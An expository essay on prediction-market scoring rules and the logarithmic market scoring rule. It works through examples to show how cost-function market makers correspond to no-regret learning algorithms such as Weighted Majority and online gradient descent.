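# Market scoring rules as learners of probability distributions

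## Scoring rules, automated market makers and regret

A prediction market trades contracts whose value depends on a future event. The usual contract pays $1 if a named outcome happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who gives the outcome a 70% chance should buy at any price below 70 cents and sell at any price above it, which is why people read the price as a probability. Many exchanges match buyers with sellers. A market scoring rule is instead an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, takes the other side of every trade and moves its quotes after each one. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the design in the early 2000s.

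In *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, Chen and Vaughan (2010) showed that such a market maker updates its prices by the same rules as a well-studied family of learning algorithms, with trades in place of training data. They also suggested that this might help explain why these markets forecast well. Distinguishing the theorem from this suggestion requires some vocabulary from market design and learning theory.

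### Paying one forecaster to be honest

A scoring rule is a formula for paying a forecaster. She reports a probability for each of N mutually exclusive outcomes, one of which then happens. If her report is r and outcome i happens, she receives a payment of sᵢ(r).

The obvious scoring formula, which pays a forecaster the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, leads her to exaggerate. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is 0.7. An honest report earns her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a report of certain rain earns 0.70.

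A proper scoring rule takes away the reason to exaggerate. In the standard definition, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out in full generality, a rule is proper if no report has a higher expected payment than the forecaster's true belief p:

Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ(p) ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ(r) for every report r.

It is strictly proper if every report other than p does strictly worse. Two strictly proper rules matter here:

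- the logarithmic score, sᵢ(r) = b log rᵢ
- the quadratic score, sᵢ(r) = b (2rᵢ − Σⱼ rⱼ²)

The positive number b sets the scale of the payments. Adding a constant for each outcome changes nothing about the incentives. With b = 1, the logarithmic score gives the rain forecaster −0.61 on average if she reports 0.7 and −0.76 if she reports 0.9, so honesty now wins. (Her scores are negative because logarithms of probabilities are; a fixed fee on top would make the job worth taking.)

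The two scores differ in ways that carry over to the markets built on them. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, whereas the quadratic score also depends on how she spread the rest. The logarithmic score also has no lower bound, so a forecaster who gave the actual outcome zero probability owes an infinite amount. Under the quadratic score, at worst she gets −b. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that much of the recent statistical literature flips the sign and asks forecasters to minimise a loss. With the sign flipped and b = 1, the logarithmic score is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

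All of this assumes a risk-neutral forecaster, someone who cares only about her expected payment.

### Sharing the rule among many traders

A scoring rule works well for one expert, but ten experts produce ten distributions, which are hard to merge. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) points to a discouraging result that if a merging method satisfies any two of three reasonable-looking conditions, the merged distribution must be identical to one expert's.

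An ordinary betting market produces a single price, but only if traders can find others to bet against. If one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows they don't, nobody will take her bets and the price won't reflect her information. It is also unclear why rational people would bet against each other at all, since one side's gain is the other's loss and anyone willing to bet probably knows something.

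Hanson's answer was to keep one public report and let anyone replace it. A trader who changes the posted distribution from p to r receives

sᵢ(r) − sᵢ(p)

when outcome i happens. In effect she pays the previous trader's score and collects her own. She cannot alter the term that comes off, so she faces the same incentive as a lone forecaster: post what she believes. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, attach a condition that will matter a good deal, namely that the argument covers a risk-neutral trader who takes part only once. Someone who plans to come back may profit from misleading the others first.

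It might seem that a sponsor who pays a score to every trader would go broke. The payments cancel instead. Let r₀ be the starting distribution and r₁, …, rₖ the reports that follow. When outcome i happens, the traders together receive

[sᵢ(r₁) − sᵢ(r₀)] + [sᵢ(r₂) − sᵢ(r₁)] + … + [sᵢ(rₖ) − sᵢ(rₖ₋₁)] = sᵢ(rₖ) − sᵢ(r₀).

Each trader receives the score of their own report minus the score of the previous one. When these payments are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, so the market maker pays only the final score minus the initial one, however many people trade. If the market uses the logarithmic score b log p and starts with N equally likely outcomes, the market maker loses the most when traders push the probability of the true outcome to 1. The loss is then b log 1 − b log(1/N) = b log N. This worst-case loss is the subsidy that gives traders as a group something to win, so a rational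 person has a reason to trade.

### Shares, prices and the cost function

A cost-function market lets people buy and sell shares instead of typing in a probability distribution, which few people want to do. Each share of outcome i pays $1 if i happens. The market maker keeps a list q of how many shares of each outcome it has sold so far. A trader who changes the list from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q), where C is the market's cost function. When a trader sells shares, this amount is negative, so the market maker pays the trader.

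The price of outcome i is the derivative pᵢ = ∂C/∂qᵢ, the cost per share of a very small purchase. A larger purchase costs more per share because buying raises the price.

Not every function C will do. Chen and Vaughan proved that the prices form a probability distribution, never negative and always summing to 1, exactly when C meets three conditions:

- C is differentiable, so that prices exist.
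- C never falls when the number of shares sold goes up.
- Selling k extra shares of every outcome raises C by exactly k.

The prices must sum to 1 because a set containing one share of each outcome always pays a dollar. If they summed to 0.95, anyone could repeatedly buy the full set and make a certain profit of five cents each time.

The logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, has the cost function and prices

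C(q) = b log(Σⱼ e^(qⱼ/b)), pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ e^(qⱼ/b).

In a market with two outcomes, Yes and No, with b = 100 and no shares sold, both prices are 0.50 and C is 100 log 2 = 69.31. A trader buys 50 Yes shares. C rises to 100 log(e^0.5 + 1) = 97.41, so she pays 28.09, about 56 cents a share, and the Yes price ends at 0.622. A second, more confident trader then buys Yes shares until the price reaches 0.80.

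| | First trader | Second trader | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes price | 0.50 to 0.622 | 0.622 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Yes shares bought | 50 | 88.63 | 138.63 |
| Cost | 28.09 | 63.54 | 91.63 |
| Profit if Yes | 21.91 | 25.09 | 47.00 |
| Profit if No | −28.09 | −63.54 | −91.63 |

The first trader's profit if Yes happens is 100 log(0.622/0.50) = 21.91, which is what the logarithmic market scoring rule would have paid her for the same change in the posted probability. The 47.00 in the last column is 100 log(0.80/0.50), because the intermediate price of 0.622 cancels. The market maker cannot lose more than 100 log 2 = 69.3, however far traders push the price.

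The example also shows why the first trader stops after 50 shares. If she thinks that Yes has a 0.622 chance, those shares have an expected profit of 3.03, and every further share would cost more than she thinks it is worth. If she bought 100 shares, she would pay 62.01 for shares she values at 62.25, which would reduce her expected profit to 0.24.

The liquidity parameter, b, determines both how far a trade moves the price and how much the sponsor can lose. With b = 1,000, the same 50 shares move the price only to 0.512, but the worst-case loss grows to 693. Berg and Proebsting, who ran many such markets inside Microsoft, called the choice of b "a vexing problem" in *Hanson's Automated Market Maker* (2009), because prices swing wildly if b is too small and hardly move if it is too large. Their rule of thumb was to choose b by deciding how large a bet should push the price to a given level.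 If a $1,000 bet on one of two equally likely outcomes should take its price to 0.99, b is about 256, and the sponsor risks about $177.

In 2010 Chen and Pennock called the LMSR the de facto standard among market makers for prediction markets, with Yahoo! and Microsoft among its users. It is no longer the standard at the large public exchanges. Kalshi runs an order book, a list of traders' standing offers, and Polymarket moved to one after starting with an automated market maker, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) gives the practical reasons: somebody must fund the subsidy up front for every market, a deployed cost function cannot respond to news, and American derivatives rules assume order books. Researchers still use the LMSR heavily. For example, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in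 LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) has language models trade in an LMSR market with two outcomes and b = 100, the same settings as in the table. But an order book has no function C that fixes its prices, so a theorem about cost functions does not automatically apply to the prices most people now see quoted.

### Learning from expert advice

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, described a market maker's main task as extracting the information implicit in other people's trades, and he called the map from trades to price changes an "inference rule". Buying suggests that the price is too low, and selling suggests that it is too high. Learning theory provides a precise setting for evaluating such rules.

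In the problem of learning from expert advice, a learner faces N experts over T rounds. An expert can be a person, a model or an option that the learner might pick. At the start of each round, the learner assigns the experts non-negative weights that sum to 1. Then every expert incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner's loss is the weighted average of theirs. The losses can come from any source, including an adversary who knows the learner's method.

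Against such an adversary no learner can promise a small total loss, since every expert might do terribly. The usual yardstick is therefore relative:

regret = the learner's total loss − the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight.

Regret is measured against the best single expert, a fixed choice called the comparator. A learner has "no regret" if its regret after T rounds, divided by T, tends to zero as T grows. Its total regret can still grow. For example, a learner whose regret is √T has no regret in this sense, because after a million rounds its regret is 1,000, an average of 0.001 per round. A no-regret learner can also perform poorly, since it may lose half the time if the best expert does.

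The natural strategy is Follow the Leader, which puts all the weight on the expert with the smallest loss so far. Chen and Vaughan give a standard example of how it fails, in which two experts have losses of 1/2 and 0 in the first round, and then their losses alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0).

After the opening round expert 2 leads, so the learner backs expert 2, who then loses 1. The experts' total losses are now 1/2 and 1, so the learner switches to expert 1, who loses 1 in the next round. The pattern repeats indefinitely. After 101 rounds the learner has lost 100.25, including 0.25 from the opening round, when it split its weight, while expert 2 has lost 50. The regret is 50.25, and it keeps growing by an average of 1/2 per round.

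Follow the Leader works well when the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution and one expert is better on average. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) explains that the lead then changes only finitely often and the regret stays bounded. But the method is unstable, because half a unit of loss is enough to decide where all the weight goes, and an adversary can choose losses that exploit this every time.

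The learner can reduce this regret by changing its weights less after each loss. The Weighted Majority algorithm, also known as Hedge, gives expert i a weight proportional to e^(−ηLᵢ), where Lᵢ is the expert's total loss so far and the learning rate η > 0 sets how strongly the weights react to losses. On the alternating losses, with η = √(log 2/101) ≈ 0.083, the current leader gets a weight of only about 0.51. The learner loses about 51.3 in total, and its regret drops from 50.25 to about 1.3. Hedge belongs to a family of algorithms called Follow the Regularized Leader, which choose weights by minimising past loss plus a convex penalty, the regularizer, that keeps the weights from changing abruptly.

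Weights proportional to e^(−ηLᵢ) closely resemble LMSR prices, which are proportional to e^(qᵢ/b). Chen, Fortnow and colleagues were the first to use this similarity formally, in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008), where they derived the LMSR's worst-case loss of b log N from the regret bound of Weighted Majority. Chen and Vaughan conversely derived low regret from bounded loss, and extended the link to convex cost functions in general.

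### From a theorem to an explanation

Economists had used the theory of rational expectations to explain why market prices should be accurate. Chen and Vaughan considered this explanation inadequate because it needs strong assumptions about traders and doesn't explain why one market mechanism should forecast better than another. They offered the link to learning as additional insight. They present it fairly confidently in the abstract and introduction, but write more cautiously in the body of the paper that the connection "hints at why" these markets "may be able to obtain accurate estimates of probability distributions in practice".

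The careful version of the claim is the one to test. The argument from the mathematics to an accurate price requires four steps. Chen and Vaughan proved the first two under certain conditions, but the other two are only hinted at.

1. **The two market forms are one mechanism.** A market that pays by differences of a strictly proper score and a market that sells shares through a convex cost function give a trader the same profit for the same change in prices, as long as all prices stay above zero.
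2. **The price updates are a no-regret algorithm fed with trades.** Outcomes play the part of the experts and shares sold play the part of losses, with the sign reversed. (The traders are not the experts, though Chen and Vaughan, in *Connections Between Markets and Learning*, admit that this is the natural first guess.) If the market maker's loss is bounded and its prices change slowly enough, the regret grows no faster than √T.
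3. **Low regret on trades means a good probability.** The regret in the theorem compares the market's prices with the best fixed outcome on the sequence of trades. Whether it rains or not does not enter the calculation, so something further has to connect a low figure on that measure with a posted 0.7 that deserves to be called the chance of rain.
4. **Real trades are the kind of data this needs.** A learning algorithm can do well by its own measure on any sequence at all, including a worthless one. For the price to be informative, the trades have to carry what people know, and actual traders run out of money, copy each other and sometimes bluff.

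## Why a scoring rule and a cost function define the same market

The buyer of 50 Yes shares earned $21.91 if Yes happened, both in the share market and under the scoring rule. Chen and Vaughan proved that the earnings match for every outcome and for a broad class of scoring rules, not just the logarithmic one. Their proof also shows where the match no longer holds.

### From shares to probabilities

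Chen and Vaughan call a cost function valid when its prices form a probability distribution. The three conditions given earlier guarantee this. A price is a slope of C, so prices are never negative exactly when C never falls as more shares are sold. Prices sum to 1 because k extra shares of every outcome raise C by k. The derivative of C with respect to k is therefore 1, and by the chain rule it is also the sum of the prices.

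If C is also convex, it has a second form:

C(q) = max over p of [p·q − R(p)].

Here p ranges over all probability distributions, p·q is short for Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ, and R is a convex function of p. The p that attains the maximum is the market's price vector. One way to read the formula is that p·q is what the market maker would expect to owe its shareholders if p were correct, and R(p) is a penalty for extreme distributions. Without R, the maximum would put all the probability on whichever outcome had sold the most shares, and a single share could swing a price from 0 to 1. (In the learning interpretation, R is the regularizer.)

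For the LMSR, R(p) = b Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is lowest when all outcomes are equally likely and rises to 0 at certainty. After the sale of 50 Yes shares with b = 100, three candidate distributions compare as follows:

| Candidate Yes price | p·q | R(p) | p·q − R(p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.500 | 25.0 | −69.3 | 94.3 |
| 0.622 | 31.1 | −66.3 | 97.4 |
| 0.800 | 40.0 | −50.0 | 90.0 |

The maximum over all distributions is 97.4, at 0.622. These are the cost and the price that the LMSR formulas gave directly.

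### Converting one into the other

Two formulas connect R to the scoring rule:

R(p) = Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ(p)

sᵢ(p) = R(p) + ∂R/∂pᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂R/∂pⱼ

So R(p) is the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes p. The formula for recovering the score comes from Gneiting and Raftery's characterisation of proper scoring rules. With two outcomes, it can be read from a graph of R against the probability of rain, using the tangent to the curve at the forecaster's report. The tangent's height at probability 1 is her score if it rains, and its height at probability 0 is her score if it stays dry. Its height at her true belief is her expected score. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so her expected score is highest when she reports her true belief and the tangent touches the curve there.

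The earlier rain forecaster believed the chance of rain was 0.7. Her expected score from reporting 0.7 was −0.61, which is the height of the curve R at 0.7. Her expected score from reporting 0.9 was −0.76, which is the height at 0.7 of the tangent drawn at 0.9. Honest reporting is optimal exactly when R is convex, because both mean that the curve never falls below its tangents.

We can check the formulas with the logarithmic score, where ∂R/∂pᵢ = b log pᵢ + b and Σⱼ pⱼ ∂R/∂pⱼ = R(p) + b, so everything cancels except b log pᵢ. The sponsor's worst-case loss is at most the highest value of R minus the lowest. For the quadratic score, R(p) = b Σᵢ pᵢ², so this bound is b(N − 1)/N. With b = 100 and two outcomes, that is $50, compared with $69.3 for the LMSR.

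### Why every trade earns the same

Suppose all prices are positive. At the maximum in the dual form, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another cannot raise p·q − R(p). So qᵢ − ∂R/∂pᵢ must be the same number for every outcome. Call it λ. Putting qᵢ = λ + ∂R/∂pᵢ into the dual form gives

C(q) = λ + Σⱼ pⱼ ∂R/∂pⱼ − R(p).

Subtract this from qᵢ, and λ drops out:

qᵢ − C(q) = R(p) + ∂R/∂pᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂R/∂pⱼ = sᵢ(p).

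In other words, the number of shares sold of an outcome, minus C, equals the score of the current prices if that outcome happens. A trader who takes the market from q to q′, and so moves the prices from p to p′, therefore makes

(q′ᵢ − qᵢ) − [C(q′) − C(q)] = sᵢ(p′) − sᵢ(p).

The left side is her profit in the share market, and the right side is her payment in the scoring-rule market. For the 50-share trade:

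| | If Yes | If No |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares sold minus C, before | 0 − 69.315 | 0 − 69.315 |
| Shares sold minus C, after | 50 − 97.408 | 0 − 97.408 |
| Profit in the share market | +21.907 | −28.093 |
| 100 log(new price / old price) | +21.907 | −28.093 |

Each set of prices can come from more than one share list. Selling one more share of every outcome raises both C and the payout by 1, without changing prices or profits. The scores sᵢ(r) are one share list that produces the prices r. Chen and Vaughan use this fact to show that a share market can reach any prices that have finite scores.

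Chen and Pennock (2012) had already worked with the same correspondence in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, which they first presented in 2007, but they did not give general conditions for when it holds. They also found a third description of the LMSR, as a bettor who thinks all outcomes equally likely, values an amount of money m at −e^(−m/b), and accepts any bet that leaves her expected utility unchanged. Up to a constant, her wealth if outcome i happens is C(q) − qᵢ. So Σᵢ e^((qᵢ − C(q))/b) must stay fixed, and solving for C gives the LMSR cost function. The scores they could describe in this way do not include the quadratic rule.

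### What happens when a price reaches zero

Chen and Vaughan's Theorem 3 pairs each convex cost function whose R is strictly convex and differentiable with exactly one scoring rule that is strictly proper, regular and differentiable. "Regular" means, roughly, that a score can be minus infinity only for an outcome to which the forecaster gave probability zero. Because R is strictly convex, only one p attains the maximum, so q determines the prices. Because R is differentiable, it has the slopes that the conversion formula uses. The markets defined by a paired cost function and scoring rule pay the same for any trade that starts and ends with every price above zero.

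The last condition matters for the quadratic rule, where prices can reach zero after a finite number of trades. With two outcomes and b = 100, its Yes price is 0.5 + (Yes shares − No shares)/400. A trader who buys 200 Yes shares pays $150 and raises the price to 1. She makes $50 if Yes and loses $150 if No, the same as under the quadratic scoring rule. If she buys 250, the last 50 cost $1 each and don't move the price. She still makes $50 if Yes but now loses $200 if No. Under the scoring rule she would still lose $150, because her payoff depends only on the price move from 0.5 to 1.

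The discrepancy comes from the step in the proof that made qᵢ − ∂R/∂pᵢ equal for all outcomes. A price can't fall below zero, so this quantity can be lower for an outcome priced at zero than for the others. Here it is 50 lower for No, which accounts for the missing $50.

This failure is fairly harmless. *A General Theory of Liquidity Provisioning for Prediction Markets* (Bhaskara, Frongillo and colleagues, 2023) points out that the trades missing from the scoring-rule version are purchases at the maximum price, which can never make a profit. The trader's mistake also gives the next trader a chance to profit without risk, by selling 50 Yes shares at $1 each and keeping the $50 if No happens. But the price is less informative in the meantime, because it is 1 whether Yes leads by 200 shares or by 2,000.

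The LMSR avoids the problem because no finite purchase takes any of its prices to zero. Step 1 therefore holds for every possible trade in the LMSR, the market that most of the literature studies.

### What convexity is for

It is worth separating the conditions, because they do different jobs and the later steps of the argument do not need all of them. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, started without a cost function and asked what a sensible market maker should satisfy:

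| Condition | Meaning | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path independence | Splitting an order into parts doesn't change its total cost | A cost function C exists |
| Instantaneous prices | Very small purchases and sales have the same price | C is differentiable |
| Information incorporation | Repeating a purchase never costs less than the first time | C is convex |
| No arbitrage | No trade makes money whatever happens | Prices form a probability distribution |
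| Expressiveness | A trader can move the prices to any belief, at least in the limit | Every distribution is reachable |

Their proof of the result about arbitrage uses convexity, but Cotton (2026), in *Non-Convex Market Makers*, showed that a market can rule out arbitrage without a convex C. For a single contract that pays $1 or nothing, a cost function offers no sure profit exactly when every possible trade, of any size, has an average price per share between $0 and $1. This condition does not require the price to rise when people buy.

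One of Cotton's examples, rescaled to such a contract, is the cost function C(q) = q/2 + 0.4 sin q. The price starts at 0.90, and buying 3.14 shares *lowers* it to 0.10. The price always stays between 0.10 and 0.90, so the average price per share in any trade does too, and there is no arbitrage.

This market, though, does not reliably reveal what traders believe. Suppose a trader gives Yes a 0.5 chance. She can buy 4.71 shares for $1.96, which she values at $2.36, or sell 1.57 shares for $1.19, which she values at $0.79. Both trades have an expected profit of $0.40. If she buys, an observer would infer that she thought 0.90 was too low, when she thought it was much too high. Information incorporation rules this out by ensuring that no trader can expect to profit both from buying a bundle and from selling it. The absence of arbitrage also does not protect the sponsor. Shares in this example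 cost about 50 cents each however many people buy, so the sponsor's loss if Yes happens has no limit.

Such a market has no regularizer R either. For each p, p·q − R(p) is affine in q, and a maximum of affine functions is convex, so a non-convex C cannot be written in the dual form and has no matching proper score. The learning interpretation therefore relies on the convexity from step 1, though a market can be free of arbitrage without it.

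A market defined by a scoring rule automatically rules out arbitrage. *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2017) proves this in two lines: if moving the report from r to r′ made a profit under every outcome, nobody would have a reason to report r, whatever her beliefs. The scoring rule does not, however, guarantee that traders can sell.

Frongillo and Waggoner consider markets in which people forecast something other than a probability, such as the most likely outcome, where a correct guess pays $1. A trader who changes the posted guess from 1 to 2 gains $1 if 2 happens and loses $1 if 1 happens. If someone else then changes the guess to 3, she cannot close her position, because changing it back to 1 would leave her losing $1 if 3 happens. Frongillo and Waggoner prove that when the number of outcomes is finite, the only scoring-rule markets that always let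 a trader cash out for more than her worst case are slight generalisations of cost-function markets. Markets for the median do not always let traders do this either. The equivalence with a share market therefore holds for probabilities and expected values, but not for every quantity that a scoring rule can elicit.

### Several market makers at once

The equivalence survives when several market makers quote the same event. A trader facing two of them will split her order in the cheapest way, so together they act as one market maker with the cost function

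C(q) = min over all splits q = q¹ + q² of [C₁(q¹) + C₂(q²)].

The combination is even simpler in terms of scoring rules. A trader who moves both makers from p to p′ collects both payments, so the scores add, and the two functions R add as well. Bhaskara and colleagues proved that these descriptions agree with each other and with a third, in which the trader buys continuously from whichever maker offers the lower price at that moment. Their theorem assumes that the makers start from a common price, and that at least one of them behaves like the LMSR near zero and keeps prices off the boundary.

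Combining LMSRs adds their liquidity parameters. Two LMSRs with b = 100, both starting at a price of 0.50, are equivalent to one with b = 200. An order for 50 Yes shares splits evenly between them, costs $26.56 and moves the price to 0.562, compared with $28.09 and 0.622 for a single LMSR with b = 100. Their worst-case losses also add. The makers don't have to cover the same outcomes. In Bhaskara and colleagues' example, one maker trades only outcomes 1 and 2 against each other and another trades only outcomes 2 and 3, and together they can move the prices from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/7, 2/7, 4/7).

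The correspondence also extends to markets that were not built for forecasting. Many cryptocurrency exchanges use a constant-function market maker, which accepts any trade that keeps some function of its reserves unchanged. *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets* (2023) connects these market makers to cost functions, and through them to scoring rules.

Trading fees complicate this. Bhaskara and colleagues proved that, with three or more contracts, no fee schedule based only on trades and holdings can meet four modest conditions at once: the makers receive exactly what the trader pays; the trader's fee depends only on her total order and the makers' combined holdings; the fee each maker receives depends only on its own share of the order and its own holdings; and every real trade incurs a fee.

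Even a flat fee per share changes how closely a price reflects traders' beliefs. Cotton shows that a maker with marginal price m and fee f in effect sells at m + f and buys at m − f. Enough such makers together form an order book, with a best bid, a best offer and more shares available at worse prices. A trader whose belief lies within f of m has no reason to trade, so the price can stay as much as f away from what she believes.

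## How trades become training data

Step 2 of the argument is that a market maker sets its prices the way a no-regret algorithm sets its weights. Chen and Vaughan proved this for cost-function markets, and step 1 extends it to market scoring rules. The proof relies mainly on the limit on the sponsor's loss. But the theorem applies to an algorithm that runs an imaginary market and chooses the size of each trade. A real market maker can't choose trade sizes, and with a fixed b its regret can grow in proportion to the number of trades.

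### Matching a market to a learning problem

Chen and Vaughan pair each of a learner's N experts with one of a market's N outcomes. The learner then simulates the market. Whenever expert i has a loss of ℓ, an imaginary trader sells εℓ shares of outcome i to the market maker, where ε is a positive number the learner chooses beforehand. The sale lowers the price of outcome i, and the learner uses the new prices as its weights for the next round.

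| Market | Learning problem |
| --- | --- |
| Outcome i | Expert i |
| Price of outcome i | Weight on expert i |
| Sale of εℓ shares of i to the market maker | Loss of ℓ for expert i |
| Shares of i sold so far, qᵢ | −ε times expert i's total loss, −εLᵢ |
| The convex function R in the dual form of C | Regularizer |
| Market maker's worst-case loss | Regret, approximately |

If L is the list of the experts' total losses, the weights are p(−εL), the market's prices at the share list −εL. For any valid cost function they form a probability distribution, and they depend only on losses that the learner has already seen, so they are legitimate weights. (A negative number of shares just means that traders have sold more than they have bought.)

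Traders buy as well as sell, while an expert's loss is never negative, but for pricing, a purchase of Yes can be treated as a loss for the No expert. Buying 10 Yes shares is the same as selling 10 No shares and buying 10 complete sets, and buying complete sets doesn't change prices.

The algorithm's name follows from the dual form of the cost function. The market's prices are the p that maximises p·q − R(p). Put q = −εL, and the same p minimises

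p·L + R(p)/ε.

The first term is the total loss the learner would have had with the weights p from the start, and the second is a convex penalty. This is Follow the Regularized Leader with R as the regularizer, and choosing a cost function means choosing the penalty. When ε is very large, the penalty has little effect and the learner behaves much like Follow the Leader, which is unstable.

The result also covers some markets that take limit orders, in which a trader names a quantity and the highest price she will pay, and the market maker fills the order until the price reaches her limit. Agrawal and colleagues had designed a family of such markets, each with an equivalent convex cost function. They saw R as a sign of how committed the market maker is to learning the true distribution, since R affects both how much it can lose and which orders it accepts. Chen and Vaughan disagree, and treat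 R as a regularizer that keeps prices stable. The mathematics supports only this more modest reading, because the formula contains no true distribution.

### Why a limited loss means low regret

The regret bound depends on two numbers, the market maker's worst-case loss B and a limit φ on how quickly prices can change. Each price pᵢ responds to each outcome's shares qⱼ at the rate ∂pᵢ/∂qⱼ. Chen and Vaughan call the prices φ-stable if the absolute values of these N² rates add up to at most φ at every share list.

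The first step is a lemma about small trades. If a trader buys or sells at most ε shares of each outcome, the amount she pays differs from the value of her shares at the posted prices by at most ε²φ/2.

The discrepancy arises because prices move while she trades. When she has completed a fraction x of her order, the prices have moved by at most xεφ. She trades at most ε shares of each outcome, so the movement changes her cost per unit of progress by at most xε²φ. The average of x between 0 and 1 is 1/2, so the total discrepancy is at most ε²φ/2. Because ε is squared, halving the size of the trade reduces this bound to a quarter.

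The simulated market runs for T rounds. The final share list is q, the trade in round t is rₜ, and the prices just before that trade are pₜ.

1. The market maker owes the most if the outcome with the most shares happens. Its loss is then at most B: maxᵢ qᵢ − [C(q) − C(0)] ≤ B.
2. Replace the money it collected with what it would have collected at posted prices. By the lemma, each trade changes the total by at most ε²φ/2: maxᵢ qᵢ − Σₜ pₜ·rₜ ≤ B + Tε²φ/2.
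3. Translate into losses. The trade rₜ is −ε times the experts' losses in round t, and pₜ is the learner's weights. So maxᵢ qᵢ is −ε times the best expert's total loss, and Σₜ pₜ·rₜ is −ε times the learner's. The left side is therefore ε times the regret.
4. Divide by ε: regret ≤ B/ε + εφT/2.
5. Choose ε = √(2B/(φT)). Both terms then equal √(BφT/2), and regret ≤ √(2BφT).

This is Chen and Vaughan's Theorem 2. It holds for every sequence of losses between 0 and 1, and since the bound grows only as √T, the method is a no-regret algorithm.

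Changing ε lowers one of the two terms in step 4 and raises the other. If ε is small, the weights barely react and the learner is slow to leave a bad expert. If ε is large, the weights fluctuate widely. The best ε depends on T, but a learner that doesn't know T can work in periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, restarting in each with a suitable ε. Chen and Vaughan say this "doubling trick" increases the bound by a factor of log T. Adding up the bounds for the separate periods gives a better result, a constant factor of about 3.4.

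The five steps don't use convexity. Convexity makes the algorithm a case of Follow the Regularized Leader, but the regret bound holds for any valid cost function with a finite B and φ, convex or not. The bound doesn't cover Cotton's non-convex example because that example has no finite B.

### Weighted Majority and gradient descent as markets

For the LMSR, a price responds to its own shares at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/b and to another outcome's shares at the rate −pᵢpⱼ/b. Ignoring signs, these add up to (2/b)(1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²), which is always below 2/b. So φ = 2/b will do, and B is b log N. The theorem then gives

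ε = b√(log N/T), regret ≤ 2√(T log N).

The parameter b cancels out of both the bound and the algorithm. The weights are proportional to e^(−εLᵢ/b), and ε/b equals √(log N/T) for any b, so the algorithm is Weighted Majority with its usual learning rate η = ε/b. Multiplying b by ten only makes the simulated traders trade ten times as many shares.

With two experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.0083 and the regret is at most 167, or 0.017 per round. In a simulated LMSR with b = 100, a loss of 1 becomes a sale of 0.83 shares, which moves a price of 0.50 to 0.498. The Hedge learner in the earlier example with alternating losses ran for only 101 rounds, so its η was ten times as large, at 0.083, and the same loss would become a sale of 8.3 shares.

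The quadratic rule leads to another well-known algorithm. While every price is above zero, its prices are linear in the number of shares:

pᵢ = 1/N + (qᵢ − average of all qⱼ)/(2b).

An expert's loss therefore subtracts from its weight, where in the LMSR it multiplies the weight by a factor below 1. This is online gradient descent, which takes a step against the gradient of the latest loss and returns to the nearest probability distribution if the step leads outside. (Once a price hits zero, the market maker still counts further shares, so strictly it runs the variant that adds up all the steps first and then finds the nearest distribution.)

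Here B = b(N − 1)/N. Chen and Vaughan show that φ is less than N²/(2b), and obtain a regret of at most N√T. Adding up the rates of change exactly gives a smaller value, φ = (N − 1)/b, which lowers the regret bound to (N − 1)√(2T/N). The table compares the bounds for T = 10,000.

| Outcomes | LMSR, stated bound | LMSR, exact φ | Quadratic, stated bound | Quadratic, exact φ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
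| 2 | 167 | 118 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 303 | 288 | 1,000 | 402 |
| 100 | 429 | 427 | 10,000 | 1,400 |

With 100 outcomes, the stated bound for the quadratic rule guarantees nothing, since no learner's regret can exceed 10,000 after 10,000 rounds. Even with the exact φ, the quadratic rule does much worse than the LMSR when there are many outcomes, though slightly better when there are two. These are worst cases over all sequences of losses, so we can't use them to predict which market would do better with a particular group of traders.

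### What happens when traders choose the size of their trades

In Theorem 2, the learner shrinks its imaginary trades as the horizon T grows. In an LMSR with b = 100, a loss of 1 becomes a sale of 0.83 shares when T is 10,000 and 0.083 shares when T is a million. The sponsor of a real market can't shrink trades this way, because the sponsor fixes b and the traders choose their own trades.

Suppose they trade at most s shares of each outcome at a time. Steps 1 and 2 of the proof still work, with s in place of ε and φ = 2/b:

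maxᵢ qᵢ − Σₜ pₜ·rₜ ≤ b log N + s²T/b.

The left side is the running market's regret on its own trades, now measured in dollars. It compares what the market maker may have to pay out with what it would have collected had it filled every order at the posted price. The right side grows linearly in T, and there is no ε left to choose that could reduce this growth to √T.

Regret may grow more slowly than its upper bound, so we use an example to check that it can grow this fast. In an LMSR with two outcomes and b = 100, one trader buys 10 Yes shares, the next buys 10 No shares, and so on.

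| Trade | Posted price of what she buys | Posted price × 10 | What she pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 Yes | 0.500 | $5.000 | $5.125 |
| 10 No | 0.475 | $4.750 | $4.875 |
| Both | | $9.750 | $10.000 |

The price returns to 0.50 after each pair. The market maker collects $10 for each pair and owes $10 whichever outcome happens, so it loses nothing. At posted prices it would have collected only $9.75. The regret rises by 25 cents with every pair and reaches about $250 after 1,000 pairs. The average regret per trade stays at 12.5 cents however long the market runs, so this market lacks the no-regret property.

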